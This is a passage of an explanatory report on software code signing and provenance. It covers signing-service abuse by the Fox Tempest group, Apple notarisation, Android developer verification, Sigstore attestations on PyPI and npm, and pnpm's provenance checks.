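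The largest recent case involved Microsoft's cloud signing service, Artifact Signing. From at least May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest used the service to sign malware for other criminals. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group created more than 1,000 certificates, each valid for 72 hours. The group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass the identity checks. Customers paid thousands of dollars, uploaded their malware to a website and got it back signed.

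One customer was a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest. It had Fox Tempest sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, then bought advertisements that led people searching for Teams to download them. The installers gave the attackers remote access to victims' computers, and in some cases the attackers then deployed ransomware.

Microsoft disabled accounts and revoked certificates, but the operators kept adapting, and in February 2026 they moved to rented virtual machines. In May, Microsoft announced in *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (Microsoft, 2026) a lawsuit, the seizure of the group's website and the shutdown of hundreds of its machines. It also said the group had tried to move its customers to another signing service. Microsoft is both the main source for this case and the company whose checks failed, so its claims about how well the disruption worked need outside confirmation.

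Zhao and colleagues suggested that Microsoft might be "highly effective in preventing abuse", because its certificates appeared on relatively little malware. Their samples ended in 2024, the year before Fox Tempest's service appeared.

### Companies that sign for their customers

A signature can also mislead when the publisher is genuine and still controls its key. Atera sells software that lets technicians manage computers remotely. In 2025, anyone with an email address could sign up for a free trial and get an installer that Atera had signed and linked to their account, according to Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025). Attackers passed off one of these installers as an app from the financial company River. Anyone who installed it gave the attackers remote control of their computer through Atera's normal service.

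The signature correctly showed that the installer came from Atera, but the person controlling it was an Atera customer. Atera could presumably use the account identifier in the installer to find the customer's account, but that might lead only to an email address. An operator that signs every customer's agent with one key would have the same problem.

Attackers used ConnectWise's remote-access program, ScreenConnect, in a similar campaign without the company signing anything new. ConnectWise stored the address of the controlling server in a part of the signature block that the signature doesn't protect, so an attacker could change the address without invalidating the signature. Blocking the certificate would have stopped the altered copies, but also the ones used by ConnectWise's legitimate customers.

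A former Microsoft product manager who was responsible for Authenticode around 2001 argues in Unmitigated Risk that the rules should ban both practices. He also points out that protecting keys better would not have prevented either attack.

### Hardware keys, cloud signing and shorter certificates

The industry's main response has been to make keys harder to steal. Morton (2022), in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys*, explains that publishers with ordinary certificates could once generate keys in software, which made the keys easy to copy. Since 1 June 2023, publishers have had to generate and keep the key for any new certificate in certified hardware, such as a USB token designed so that the key can't be copied off it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Code Signing* originally set the date at 15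 November 2022.

A publisher can also use a cloud service that keeps the key in certified hardware and signs files on request. The publisher then does not have to handle a token, but anyone who gets into its account may be able to sign malware without obtaining the key. Before signing, the service must authenticate the customer with more than a password, or authenticate the customer's server. Signing services have also had to undergo audits since mid-2024.

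The CA/Browser Forum next shortened how long certificates can last. Those issued since 1 March 2026 are valid for at most 460 days, down from 39 months. The forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records seven certificate authorities in favour, none against and two abstaining. Microsoft, which proposed the change, cast the only vote on behalf of software makers.

For a small developer, the price of a certificate matters more than the loss of multi-year discounts. Zhao and colleagues found that DigiCert charged $539 for an ordinary one-year certificate and $1,536 for a three-year one, so three one-year certificates would cost only about 5% more. CodeSigningStore's *Why EV Code Signing is Needed*, a reseller's page, lists EV certificates from about $278 a year. More frequent renewals may be a bigger nuisance, since a new certificate can bring back SmartScreen warnings. The certificate authority can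 reuse an ordinary publisher's identity evidence for up to 825 days, so it doesn't have to repeat every check at each renewal.

There is little evidence on whether these measures worked. Zhao and colleagues call the hardware rule a notable improvement but don't measure its effect, and their data can't distinguish a fall in thefts from changes in how authorities report them. Compliance is also uncertain, because a publisher can satisfy the authority with its own internal audit. Compliance with an earlier set of requirements, which Microsoft told authorities to follow from February 2017, was initially low. Kim and colleagues checked the policies of ten leading authorities and found that only one complied.

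Shorter certificate lifetimes should limit how long a thief can sign new malware with a stolen key. They are less of an obstacle to fraudulent applicants, who already preferred certificates lasting about a year, which the new limit still allows. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 84% of the certificates that attackers had obtained directly from authorities lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those used on harmless software.

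Fox Tempest got around all three measures. It used a cloud service, which the rules require to keep keys in hardware, and its certificates lasted three days, but these protections didn't help once the service had accepted a false identity. Timestamps can also keep a signature valid long after such a certificate expires. Microsoft first saw one of the group's signing certificates on 18 March 2026 and was still seeing it on 11 May.

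### Using the publisher's name

The publisher's name could sometimes have warned victims. The fake Teams installers presumably carried one of Fox Tempest's stolen identities, so a user who knew to expect Microsoft's name might have noticed the mismatch. But users often don't know which name to expect, and the name can be genuine, as it was with Atera.

The name on signed malware usually led investigators to another victim. Kim and colleagues found malware signed in the names of a Korean delivery company and an Oregon resident, neither of whom seemed to be connected with software. When a key had been stolen, investigators could at least use the name to warn the key's owner, but not to identify the thief. The malware's victims could hardly expect compensation from a company that had itself been robbed or impersonated.

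Microsoft's investigators connected Fox Tempest to a few internet addresses, cryptocurrency payments, a Telegram channel and a code repository, all better leads than the names on its certificates. Because Microsoft ran the signing service, it could also close the accounts and revoke the certificates. Still, in its two descriptions of the case, Microsoft doesn't name anyone behind Fox Tempest.

Certificates helped investigators link separate pieces of malware, especially when attackers reused a key. Zhao and colleagues found 251 certificates with the same public key but 89 different publisher names, spread across 26 countries. All the programs signed with them belonged to InstallCore, an adware platform that offered signing to its customers, although the names suggested 89 unrelated publishers. The researchers think InstallCore reused the key for convenience.

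## Apple and Android requirements to identify developers

On the Mac, Apple checks the developer's identity, issues the certificate and scans the program, and its operating system refuses by default to open programs that haven't been through this process. This is an example of a platform requirement, a rule by which an operating system, app store or package registry refuses or penalises unsigned software. Windows, by contrast, usually lets people run an unsigned program after a warning, and outside certificate authorities check most publishers' identities. Google is introducing a requirement for Android developers to identify themselves.

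### Developer ID and notarisation

Mac users can get programs from Apple's App Store or from a developer's own website. To distribute a program outside the store, a developer joins Apple's developer programme, which costs $99 a year, and gets a certificate called a Developer ID. She signs the program with it and uploads the program to Apple for notarisation, an automated scan for malicious code. A program that passes gets a ticket confirming the result, according to Apple's *Signing your apps for Gatekeeper*. Apple's staff do not review the program by hand, although they do review App Store programs that way.

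When someone first opens a downloaded program on a Mac, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarised it and that nobody has altered it, as Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* explains. If the program passes, the user only has to confirm that they want to open it. If it isn't notarised, macOS warns that Apple could not verify that it is free of malware. The warning has no button to open the program, so the user has to find the override in the system settings.

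The usual confirmation message gives the program's name and where it came from, but not the developer's name, so the user generally doesn't know who the developer is, though Apple does. On Windows, users often don't know which developer name to expect. Apple's approach avoids that problem, but users have to rely on Apple to act on the name.

Apple tightened the rules in stages. When it introduced Gatekeeper in 2012, a program needed only a Developer ID signature, and users could choose a setting that allowed programs from anywhere. Apple hid that setting in 2016. In 2018, it began encouraging developers to have their programs notarised, and MacRumors (2018) reported that notarised programs would get a "more streamlined" Gatekeeper message. In April 2019, Apple made notarisation compulsory for developers new to Developer ID. With macOS 10.15, released that October, it extended the rule to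 all programs from outside the App Store, but relaxed some technical conditions until early 2020. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* specifies that the rule applies under Gatekeeper's default settings.

Until 2024, users could override Gatekeeper by Control-clicking a program. Apple removed that shortcut in macOS Sequoia. Users can still run unnotarised programs, but few are likely to find the override unless someone tells them where it is.

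### Malware that Apple notarised

In August 2020, a website imitating Homebrew, a popular tool for installing Mac software, was distributing a fake Adobe Flash Player update that Apple had notarised. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, found that the update contained Shlayer, common malware that installs adware. Apple revoked the developer's certificate on 28 August, but two days later Wardle found the site distributing new versions, which Apple had also notarised.

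Automated scans also miss programs that fetch their malicious code later. In December 2025, Jamf, which makes software for managing Macs, reported finding the password stealer MacSync in a signed and notarised program. The program downloaded and ran the malicious script only after the user opened it. After Jamf reported the certificate, Apple revoked it. Earlier versions of MacSync had avoided Gatekeeper by persuading victims to run a command themselves.

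Flaws in Gatekeeper have let other malware avoid the check. In April 2021, Apple fixed one that allowed a specially built program to open without any warning. Shlayer's distributors had been exploiting the flaw since at least January. These cases don't show how often notarisation fails, because they leave out the malicious programs that Apple's scan rejected.

Apple can respond faster than the certificate authorities that serve Windows because it controls both revocation and enforcement. It can revoke one program's notarisation, or revoke the developer's certificate so that Gatekeeper rejects everything signed with it. Macs check for revoked notarisations in the background. According to Apple's *Mac app security enhancements*, the built-in antivirus tool XProtect also blocks known malware and removes it from computers where it has already run. But revocation can't undo the theft of passwords,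 and as the Shlayer case shows, attackers can get another program notarised within days.

Central control also creates a single point of failure. On 12 November 2020, the Apple server that Macs use to check whether a certificate is still valid became very slow, and people around the world had trouble opening programs they had used for years. Critics pointed out that these checks, which use a protocol called OCSP, reached Apple unencrypted and revealed whose software people were opening. Apple promised to encrypt the checks and let users opt out. *Posts Tagged "Gatekeeper"*, an index on the Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog, includes a 2022 post titled "Still No Preference to Opt Out of OCSP".

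### Android's self-signed keys

Android has always required a signature on every app, but developers can make their own keys and certificates without anyone checking who they are. A phone installs an update over the old version only if the update comes from the holder of the same key, which prevents an impostor from replacing the app with a malicious version. Someone installing the app for the first time can't learn from the signature who made it.

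A scammer can make a new signing key whenever Google blocks an app. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a common scam in Southeast Asia in which a caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger and persuades them to install a "verification app" from outside Google's store. The app is malware that reads the victim's notifications. When the victim logs in to their real banking app, the malware captures the security code and the scammer empties the account. Forsythe, who is responsible for Android app safety at Google, calls removing such apps one at a time an endless game of "whack-a-mole".

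Google responded in August 2025 by announcing that developers would have to prove their identity and register their apps before people could install the apps normally on certified Android devices, which come with Google's services. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compared the process to an airport ID check, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app.

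An individual developer submits identity documents. An organisation also needs a verified website and a D-U-N-S business number, which can take up to 28 days to arrive. The developer then registers each app's package name, a unique label such as "com.example.photos", and her certificate's fingerprint. For an existing app, she proves she holds the key by signing a file with it, as Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* explains. Google's records then link the previously anonymous key to a named person or company.

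The old system didn't require such records, and some apps don't fit the new one easily. Google says a developer who has lost her key can't register her app's package name. Different developers may also have used the same package name for years. Google may then advise one of them to choose another name or ask for an additional review.

### Where Android verification stood in late 2026

Google planned to apply the rule to every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. It later narrowed the first phase to seven app stores: its own and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. This phase took effect on 30 September for devices running Android 7 or later. Google does not yet enforce the rule on apps from other stores, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

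In November, Google announced that the worldwide rollout would start in January 2027. The company said it would begin with the same seven distributors and extend the rule to all sources of apps over several months (quoted in Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

Developers have three ways to distribute an app under the new rules. The table follows Google's *Android developer verification*, except for the 50-device limit, which Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. The limit had been 20.

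| | Full distribution | Limited distribution | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Registration fee | $25 outside Google Play | None | None |
| Where the app can go | Any store or website | Up to 50 devices | Anywhere except stores that require verification |
| What users do | Install as before | Accept an invitation | Use the "advanced flow" or a connected computer |

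The advanced flow is a one-time procedure for people who want to install unregistered apps. Forsythe (2026) sets out the steps in another post titled *Android developer verification*. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and unlocks it again. A day later, they confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, but the phone still shows a warning before each installation.

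Google designed these steps to disrupt scam calls. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote access, and the one-day wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone for help. A scammer could call back the next day, but would risk losing many victims in the meantime.

Some Android apps and devices are exempt. According to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, companies can install unregistered apps from their own store on devices they manage. Developers can also install unregistered apps from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a tool they already use for testing. Holwerda (2026) points out in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* that versions of Android without Google's services, such as LineageOS, are unaffected.

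The first phase provides little evidence on whether verification reduces fraud. Google Play had been verifying developers since 2023, and the scams Google describes mostly involve apps from outside the stores, which the rule won't cover until later in the rollout.

### Why so many developers complied

By November 2026, millions of apps were registered, and according to Google they accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. The share was this high partly because Google had automatically registered 99% of the apps on Google Play. Forsythe warned the remaining Play developers that Google would remove their apps from the store worldwide if they didn't register them by 30 September. A few very popular apps also contribute far more to the share of installs than thousands of small ones.

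Apple and Android come close to what Schorlemmer and colleagues recommended, which was to combine a signing requirement with a dedicated tool. Maven Central had only the requirement, and Docker Hub had only the tool. Apple's programming software, Xcode, can sign a program and submit it for notarisation, and Google lets developers register apps automatically as part of their release process.

Enforcement by default probably also keeps signatures in good condition. An expired key on Maven Central can go unnoticed for years because few people check. If a Mac developer forgets to have a program notarised, her users can't open it normally and will soon complain.

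Developers also have few alternatives. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) reports a count by F-Droid, an independent app store, that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. A developer who refuses to register therefore makes her app harder to install for almost all Android users outside China. A package registry would have less power over its maintainers because they can publish their code elsewhere.

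Because these platforms combined a single gatekeeper, default enforcement and automated tools, it is hard to say which mattered most. Android's earlier history suggests that signing wasn't the difficult part, since developers signed every app for more than fifteen years. Opponents of the new rule object to giving Google their names, and they cite those signatures as one of the safeguards that they say make the rule unnecessary.

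### The dispute over compulsory identification

In February 2026, Keep Android Open's open letter *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026) called on Google to withdraw the requirement. The 54 signatories, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project and F-Droid, argued that Android already protected users with warnings, a malware scanner and restrictions on what apps can do, and that Google had shown no evidence that these protections were insufficient.

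Google's main statistic, from Frey's announcement, is that apps downloaded from the internet accounted for more than 50 times as much malware as apps on Google Play. The announcement doesn't explain how Google counted. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much identity checks would help, because Google also reviews and scans the apps on Google Play. Frey wrote that Google had seen verification help on Google Play since 2023, but gave no before-and-after figures.

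Verification plausibly still raises scammers' costs, because a banned scammer would need a new identity as well as a new key. But identity checks didn't stop Fox Tempest on Windows, so organised groups may just buy more identities. Verification seems more likely to stop small operators than well-funded ones.

Fees are the easiest objection to answer. Google says the $25 covers administrative costs, and students and hobbyists can get a free account. But some developers would face obstacles even if registration were free. The letter mentions people in countries where sanctions prevent Google from registering them, and humanitarian organisations that need to release an app quickly.

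Anonymity is harder to accommodate. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argued in *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) that making developers register their legal names endangers their safety. An activist who makes an app for evading censorship may have good reason to hide from her own government. Google replies that it will handle the information under its privacy policy and follow its existing legal process when governments ask for it. That won't reassure the activist if her government can lawfully demand her name. Without registering, she could distribute her app only to 50 devices or to people willing to go through the advanced flow.

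F-Droid builds open-source apps from their published code, so users can check that an app matches its source without knowing who wrote it. heise online's *F-Droid* reports that in September 2025, before Google announced the advanced flow, the project said it could neither register apps on behalf of their developers nor force volunteers to register with Google, and predicted that the rule would end it. Google has since published instructions for registering apps on open-source registries, and tools that let other stores register apps with a developer's permission. These may help developers who are willing to identify themselves, but not apps whose developers have disappeared or refuse to register.

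The letter's broadest objection is that Google could disable any app, for any reason, across Android. Google replies that it only confirms who developers are, and that verified developers can still distribute apps wherever they like. But it writes in its guide that linking apps to developers helps it "enforce safety policies, and remove malicious networks". Verification would do little against repeat offenders if Google couldn't exclude them, and it could use that same power against a developer who had done nothing malicious.

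Apple has used its equivalent power in a commercial dispute. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of its game Fortnite, which broke the App Store's rules, and Apple closed Epic's developer account. Epic then announced that it could no longer sign updates for Fortnite on the Mac, even though it distributed that version outside the App Store. Under Google's plan, an excluded Android developer could still release unregistered apps, but users who hadn't already allowed such apps would have to wait a day or use a computer to install one.

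## Keyless signing and build attestations on PyPI and npm

Unlike Apple, PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, don't require signatures. Since 2023, they have tried to remove the work that made PGP signing so unreliable, above all looking after a key. In keyless signing, software creates a new key for each release, uses it once and throws it away. A certificate ties that key to a login or an automated workflow, so nobody has to store a long-term key.

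### How a keyless signature works

Suppose the developer of the photo program keeps her code on GitHub and publishes the program on PyPI. When version 2.1 is ready, she starts a workflow, a script that builds the package and uploads it. The script runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and signs the release with Sigstore, a free public signing service:

1. GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, workflow file and commit it is running from.
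2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The workflow signs an attestation with the private key, then discards the key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate.
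6. The workflow uploads the package and the attestation to PyPI.

If a user checks the release a year later, the certificate will have expired. The log entry shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature still counts. Timestamps serve the same purpose for Windows programs.

PyPI can't safely publish the identity token itself because the token is a secret, according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the system. PyPI could publish the information in the token, but users would then have to trust PyPI to copy it honestly. The Fulcio certificate contains the same information in a form that anyone can check.

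### What an attestation contains

The attestation that PyPI's standard upload tool produces gives the package file's name and hash, and the accompanying certificate identifies the repository and workflow. For one JavaScript library, Santos-Grueiro shows a certificate that names the workflow file "release.yml" on the main branch of the project's repository.

npm's attestations use a fuller format called SLSA provenance. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it covers the repository and commit, the workflow, how the build ran and when the log recorded the attestation. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) adds that the format also has room for build settings and the hashes of the components that went into the package.

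SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) ranks builds by how hard it would be to fake their provenance. At Build Level 1, provenance exists, but someone could easily forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep the signing keys away from the project's own build steps. The levels rate only the build process, so a program that steals passwords could come from a Level 3 build.

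An attestation can also record the wrong commit. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, rebuilt packages from the recorded commits and investigated why some results differed from the published files. They traced 11 of the 185 causes they identified to mismatched commits. Often a workflow had committed a change to the source and then published the package, but the provenance recorded the commit that had started the workflow.

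### Trusted publishing and default settings

Maintainers who automated their releases used to store an upload token, in effect a password, with their build service. Anyone who copied the token could publish in their name. With trusted publishing, the maintainer instead tells the registry once which workflow may publish the package. At each release, the workflow presents its identity token. If the token matches the registration, the registry exchanges it for a short-lived upload credential, as Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains for npm.

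PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. npm followed in July 2025, at first for workflows on GitHub Actions and GitLab, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

Trusted publishing controls who can upload a package, whereas an attestation leaves evidence for other people to check. A registry could offer either without the other, but Sigstore accepts the same kind of identity token that trusted publishing uses, so a project that has set up trusted publishing can sign without further setup. Since late October 2024, PyPI's standard upload action for GitHub has produced attestations by default for projects that publish from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing (PyPI, 2024). Roughly 20,000 packages could immediately start producing attestations without their maintainers changing anything.

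PyPI also checks each attestation at upload and refuses any that fail, a safeguard that its PGP signatures lacked.

According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), maintainers have been able to add provenance on npm since 2023. Since July 2025, npm has generated it automatically for packages that use trusted publishing.

PyPI (2025) reports that more than 20% of the year's uploads came through trusted publishing and that 17% of all uploads included an attestation. If nearly all the attestations came from trusted publishers, up to about 85% of trusted-publishing uploads had one. By contrast, only 1.2% of the files in Schorlemmer and colleagues' PyPI sample had PGP signatures from their maintainers.

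The difference can't all be credited to the default setting, because other things changed at the same time. Maintainers no longer had to look after keys. Trusted publishing was also useful in itself, because it spared them from managing upload tokens. The number of PyPI projects using trusted publishing grew from about 19,600 in November 2024 to more than 50,000 by the end of 2025.

The 0.1% rate for optional Sigstore signatures on Maven Central suggests that few maintainers will sign if it is an extra task, even when they have no key to manage. Attestations most likely grew on PyPI because maintainers adopted trusted publishing for convenience and got attestations along with it. Some may not know that their releases have attestations, so a high adoption rate doesn't show that maintainers care about signing.

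### How many packages have attestations

Published adoption figures range from 2% to 51%, largely because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Period | Share with an attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release of the 360 most-downloaded PyPI projects | November 2024 | 5% |
| All uploads to PyPI | 2025 | 17% |
| Latest version of the 50 most-downloaded npm packages | April 2026 | 12% |
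| Latest release of every package in four registries | May 2026 | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | April 2024 to September 2026 | 51.4% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases | April 2024 to September 2026 | 25.9% |

The first figure, from Trail of Bits, dates from about two weeks after PyPI turned attestations on by default. Only 18 of the 360 projects had attestations, but around two thirds hadn't released anything since the change. About 15% of the projects that had released something since then had attestations.

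The 17% is a share of 2025 uploads, so projects that release often weigh more heavily. A project that published every day counts hundreds of times, and projects that published nothing that year are left out.

Solarin and colleagues counted each package once, including packages abandoned before attestations existed. They covered PyPI, npm, RubyGems (for Ruby) and crates.io (for Rust). Crates.io doesn't publish signed attestations, so they counted its own records of trusted publishing instead.

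The two highest figures come from Santos-Grueiro, who included only packages with at least four releases in the period. In one of his samples, which covered five registries, about half of the popular candidates qualified, but only 13.7% of the random ones did. The 25.9% therefore applies only to npm packages with that many releases. If few of the excluded packages had provenance, the share among all packages would be around 3.5% (13.7% of 25.9%), consistent with Solarin and colleagues' range.

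His groups were also small, with about 110 npm packages in each. In the three samples he combined, the share of popular npm packages with provenance ranged from 39.0% to 60.0%. The PyPI shares also varied, from 40.0% to 52.5% for popular packages and from 20.4% to 31.6% for random ones.

The April 2026 count comes from one developer's audit, *I audited the top 50 npm packages*. Six of the 50 had provenance, and two of those six shared a release process. This share may be so far below 51.4% because many of npm's most-downloaded packages are small, finished components that rarely need a new release, so their maintainers have little occasion to add provenance, however easy it is.

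Packages that adopt attestations usually keep them. Santos-Grueiro found 188 packages with an attestation or provenance on at least one stable release. Of these, 19 (10.1%) later published a stable release without one.

Adoption may be slower among the remaining projects, because the early adopters seem to manage their releases more carefully. When Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages without using the information in attestations, their success rate was 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points higher, depending on the registry, for packages that had attestations than for those that didn't.

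### npm's limits on stored tokens

npm has also made the old way of publishing less convenient. In 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud stole maintainers' credentials and used them to infect hundreds of npm packages. Holterhoff (2026), in *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*, describes the response of GitHub, which runs npm. It announced plans to eliminate an older type of token called "classic", shorten the lifetime of publishing tokens, require stronger login checks and speed up the move to trusted publishing.

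In December 2025, npm probably revoked only classic tokens and left newer types of long-lived token in use. *The npm supply chain in 2026* (2026) reports that npm revoked every long-lived token that month, but in September 2026, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) still described maintainers keeping one for releases that trusted publishing couldn't handle.

These limits push maintainers towards trusted publishing, and therefore towards provenance, but npm still accepts packages without provenance.

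Some maintainers had good reasons not to switch. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, judged trusted publishing "not yet ready for adoption in critical projects" in *Publishing securely on npm*. Maintainers had to configure each package by hand, and some look after hundreds. A mismatch as small as a capital letter could break provenance without an obvious error.

GitHub has since removed several obstacles. In February 2026, it let maintainers configure trusted publishing for many packages at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). In April, it added support for CircleCI, another build service, and said that trusted publishing then covered "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider" (*npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI*, 2026). This means that most publishers used a build service that npm supports,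 not that most had switched to trusted publishing. Since September, a package can have several approved workflows, for example one for test versions and another for finished releases.

The foundation also pointed out that a package could adopt trusted publishing and still accept uploads made with a stored token, so a thief who stole the token could still upload. npm and crates.io now let maintainers refuse token uploads. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 18 of 26 crates.io packages with a trusted publisher had turned this setting on. But an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can turn it off.

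npm's newest option brings a person back into the process. With staged publishing, a workflow uploads a release, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor, such as a security key. The workflow's signature can show where the release came from. The approval adds evidence that somebody with access to the maintainer's account meant to publish it.

### Interviews with signing experts

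Kelechi Kalu of Purdue University led two interview studies of software signing inside companies. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, the researchers asked 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations where their teams made signatures and where they checked them. They recruited participants first from the organising committee of KubeCon, a cloud-computing conference, and then through industry contacts and recommendations.

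All 18 participants said their teams signed finished products, but only four reported checking signatures on source code before building it. Two checked the build's signature before release, and three sometimes checked signatures on outside components. One participant thought everyone on the team signed their commits but said that if somebody stopped, "I don't think much would really happen".

Ten participants mentioned problems with key management. Six described trouble fitting signing into their existing systems, and six complained that nobody verified signatures. Five thought engineers lacked the necessary expertise. Four had experienced attacks on their software supply chain, but none reported changing how they signed as a result, which fits Schorlemmer and colleagues' finding for package registries.

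*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* examines Sigstore through interviews with 17 experts. Thirteen worked at organisations that used it. Six of those had previously used no signing tool, three had switched from PGP, two from an older tool called Notary and two from in-house or proprietary tools.

Eight participants praised Sigstore's ease of use. One described it as "just one command to sign something and then one more command to verify it". Their complaints mostly concerned use inside companies:

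- Six had trouble with the transparency log. It is public, so signing internal software can expose information about it, and computers without an internet connection can't consult it.
- Six mentioned delays or limits on how many signatures the free public service would make.
- Six found the documentation inadequate, including the instructions for running a private copy of Sigstore. Only two participants had a private copy working.

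Participants also said very little about monitoring the log for misuse.

Frustration with PGP and Notary was a major reason for switching to Sigstore, along with its features and large user community. Personal ties mattered too. One participant said many of their company's first 10 to 20 employees had been involved in the Sigstore community. The four participants who hadn't adopted it mostly gave organisational reasons, such as a policy against relying on outside open-source projects.

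The two studies almost certainly draw on the same interviews, so where they agree, they don't independently confirm each other. The first paper leaves out the interview questions about tools. The participants' roles and years of experience match in both papers, except that one person is missing from the second. According to the second paper, the researchers excluded an eighteenth interviewee who knew too little about the signing tool.

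They also seem to differ on the influence of government rules and industry standards. The first reports that these had no direct effect on whether organisations adopted signing. In the second, four participants cited them as reasons for choosing Sigstore. Deciding to sign and choosing a tool are separate decisions, so both results could be right. But with so few participants, a finding can depend heavily on which question the researchers asked.

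The interviews are useful for identifying obstacles but not for measuring how common they are. The researchers surveyed the Sigstore community to find out, but had only seven usable responses after five months. Their recruitment also favoured people who already liked Sigstore. One of the researchers contributes to the project, but the team kept that person out of the study design and initial analysis.

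All the participants worked for companies, so the studies don't represent the volunteers who maintain many packages on PyPI and npm. The interviews took place between November 2023 and February 2024, before PyPI turned attestations on by default and before npm offered trusted publishing. The participants only described their experiences, and nobody watched them sign or verify anything, so there is no success rate to compare with Whitten and Tygar's PGP experiment.

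### Dependence on GitHub and Sigstore

Keyless signing removes the key that a thief could steal from a maintainer, but users have to trust the companies that vouch for her workflow. Nearly all the keyless identities in Santos-Grueiro's samples came from GitHub Actions. For a typical npm package with provenance, GitHub stores the code, runs the build, issues the identity token and operates the registry.

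Sigstore's log and its certificate authority, Fulcio, provide some independence, but Fulcio relies on GitHub's tokens. If an attacker obtained false tokens from GitHub, Fulcio would issue valid certificates for them. The log would still record the signatures, but the interviews suggest that few people monitor it.

One interviewee wanted to remove Fulcio from the process and was considering OpenPubkey, a tool that relies directly on the identity provider. That would leave one less organisation to trust, but signing would still depend just as much on the identity provider.

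The registries now accept more providers. PyPI also accepts workflows from GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState. In 2025, it added support for companies' own GitLab servers and let organisations use their own identity providers. A maintainer who builds packages on her laptop has no workflow to register, so she still has to use a token.

GitHub's central position also affects who could trace a malicious release to a person. Unlike a Windows certificate, which names a company or individual, a workflow's certificate names only a repository, whose owner may use a pseudonym. Investigators can use the certificate to find the source code and the build, but they may need GitHub's account records to find out who controls the repository.

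## What checking provenance catches and what it misses

Attestations don't protect anyone unless somebody checks them. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that downloads JavaScript packages from npm, has offered an automatic check. It refuses to install a release that has weaker evidence of where it came from than the package's earlier releases had.

Checking provenance is meant to catch attackers who steal a maintainer's password or upload token. Such an attacker can publish under the maintainer's name but usually bypasses the project's workflow, so the malicious release may lack the provenance the workflow would have added.

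### pnpm's no-downgrade rule

pnpm gives each release one of three ranks. A release from a trusted publisher ranks highest, a release with provenance alone ranks second, and a release with neither ranks lowest. pnpm blocks a release that ranks below any earlier release of the same package.

"Earlier" refers to the publication date, not the version number. If a project releases version 7 with provenance and later publishes a fix for version 6 without it, pnpm will block the fix.

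Zoltan Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, announced the rule in *pnpm 10.21* and added a way to exempt particular packages or versions in *pnpm 10.22*, the next release. The rule is off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on by September 2026, and 37.1% of them exempted at least some releases.

### Legitimate releases that the rule blocks

To measure how often the rule blocks installation, Santos-Grueiro turned it on and tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 997 others drawn at random from packages updated within about a day of each other. pnpm refused to install 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%).

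The problem was usually with one of the package's dependencies (the other packages it needs to work) rather than with the package itself. A single blocked release can therefore stop many installs, and just 34 releases caused the 92 failures. More than half of the failures involved backports, which are changes that maintainers publish for an older version of a package after releasing a newer one.

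One backport, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. Developers download semver, which compares version numbers, about a billion times a week. In June 2023, its maintainers released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a security flaw. In July, a maintainer published the same fix by hand, without provenance, for people still using version 6. pnpm's rule rejects that release as a "possible package takeover", which blocks the security fix. The project hasn't released another version 6 since, and 994 of the repositories that use the rule exempt this exact release.

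The 1.6% figure depends so heavily on semver that it could easily have been different. Santos-Grueiro's 95% interval runs from 0.0% to 4.5%, and without semver 6.3.1 the rate might have been as low as 0.2%. The rate for recently updated packages depends less on one release, with an interval of 4.1% to 11.7%.

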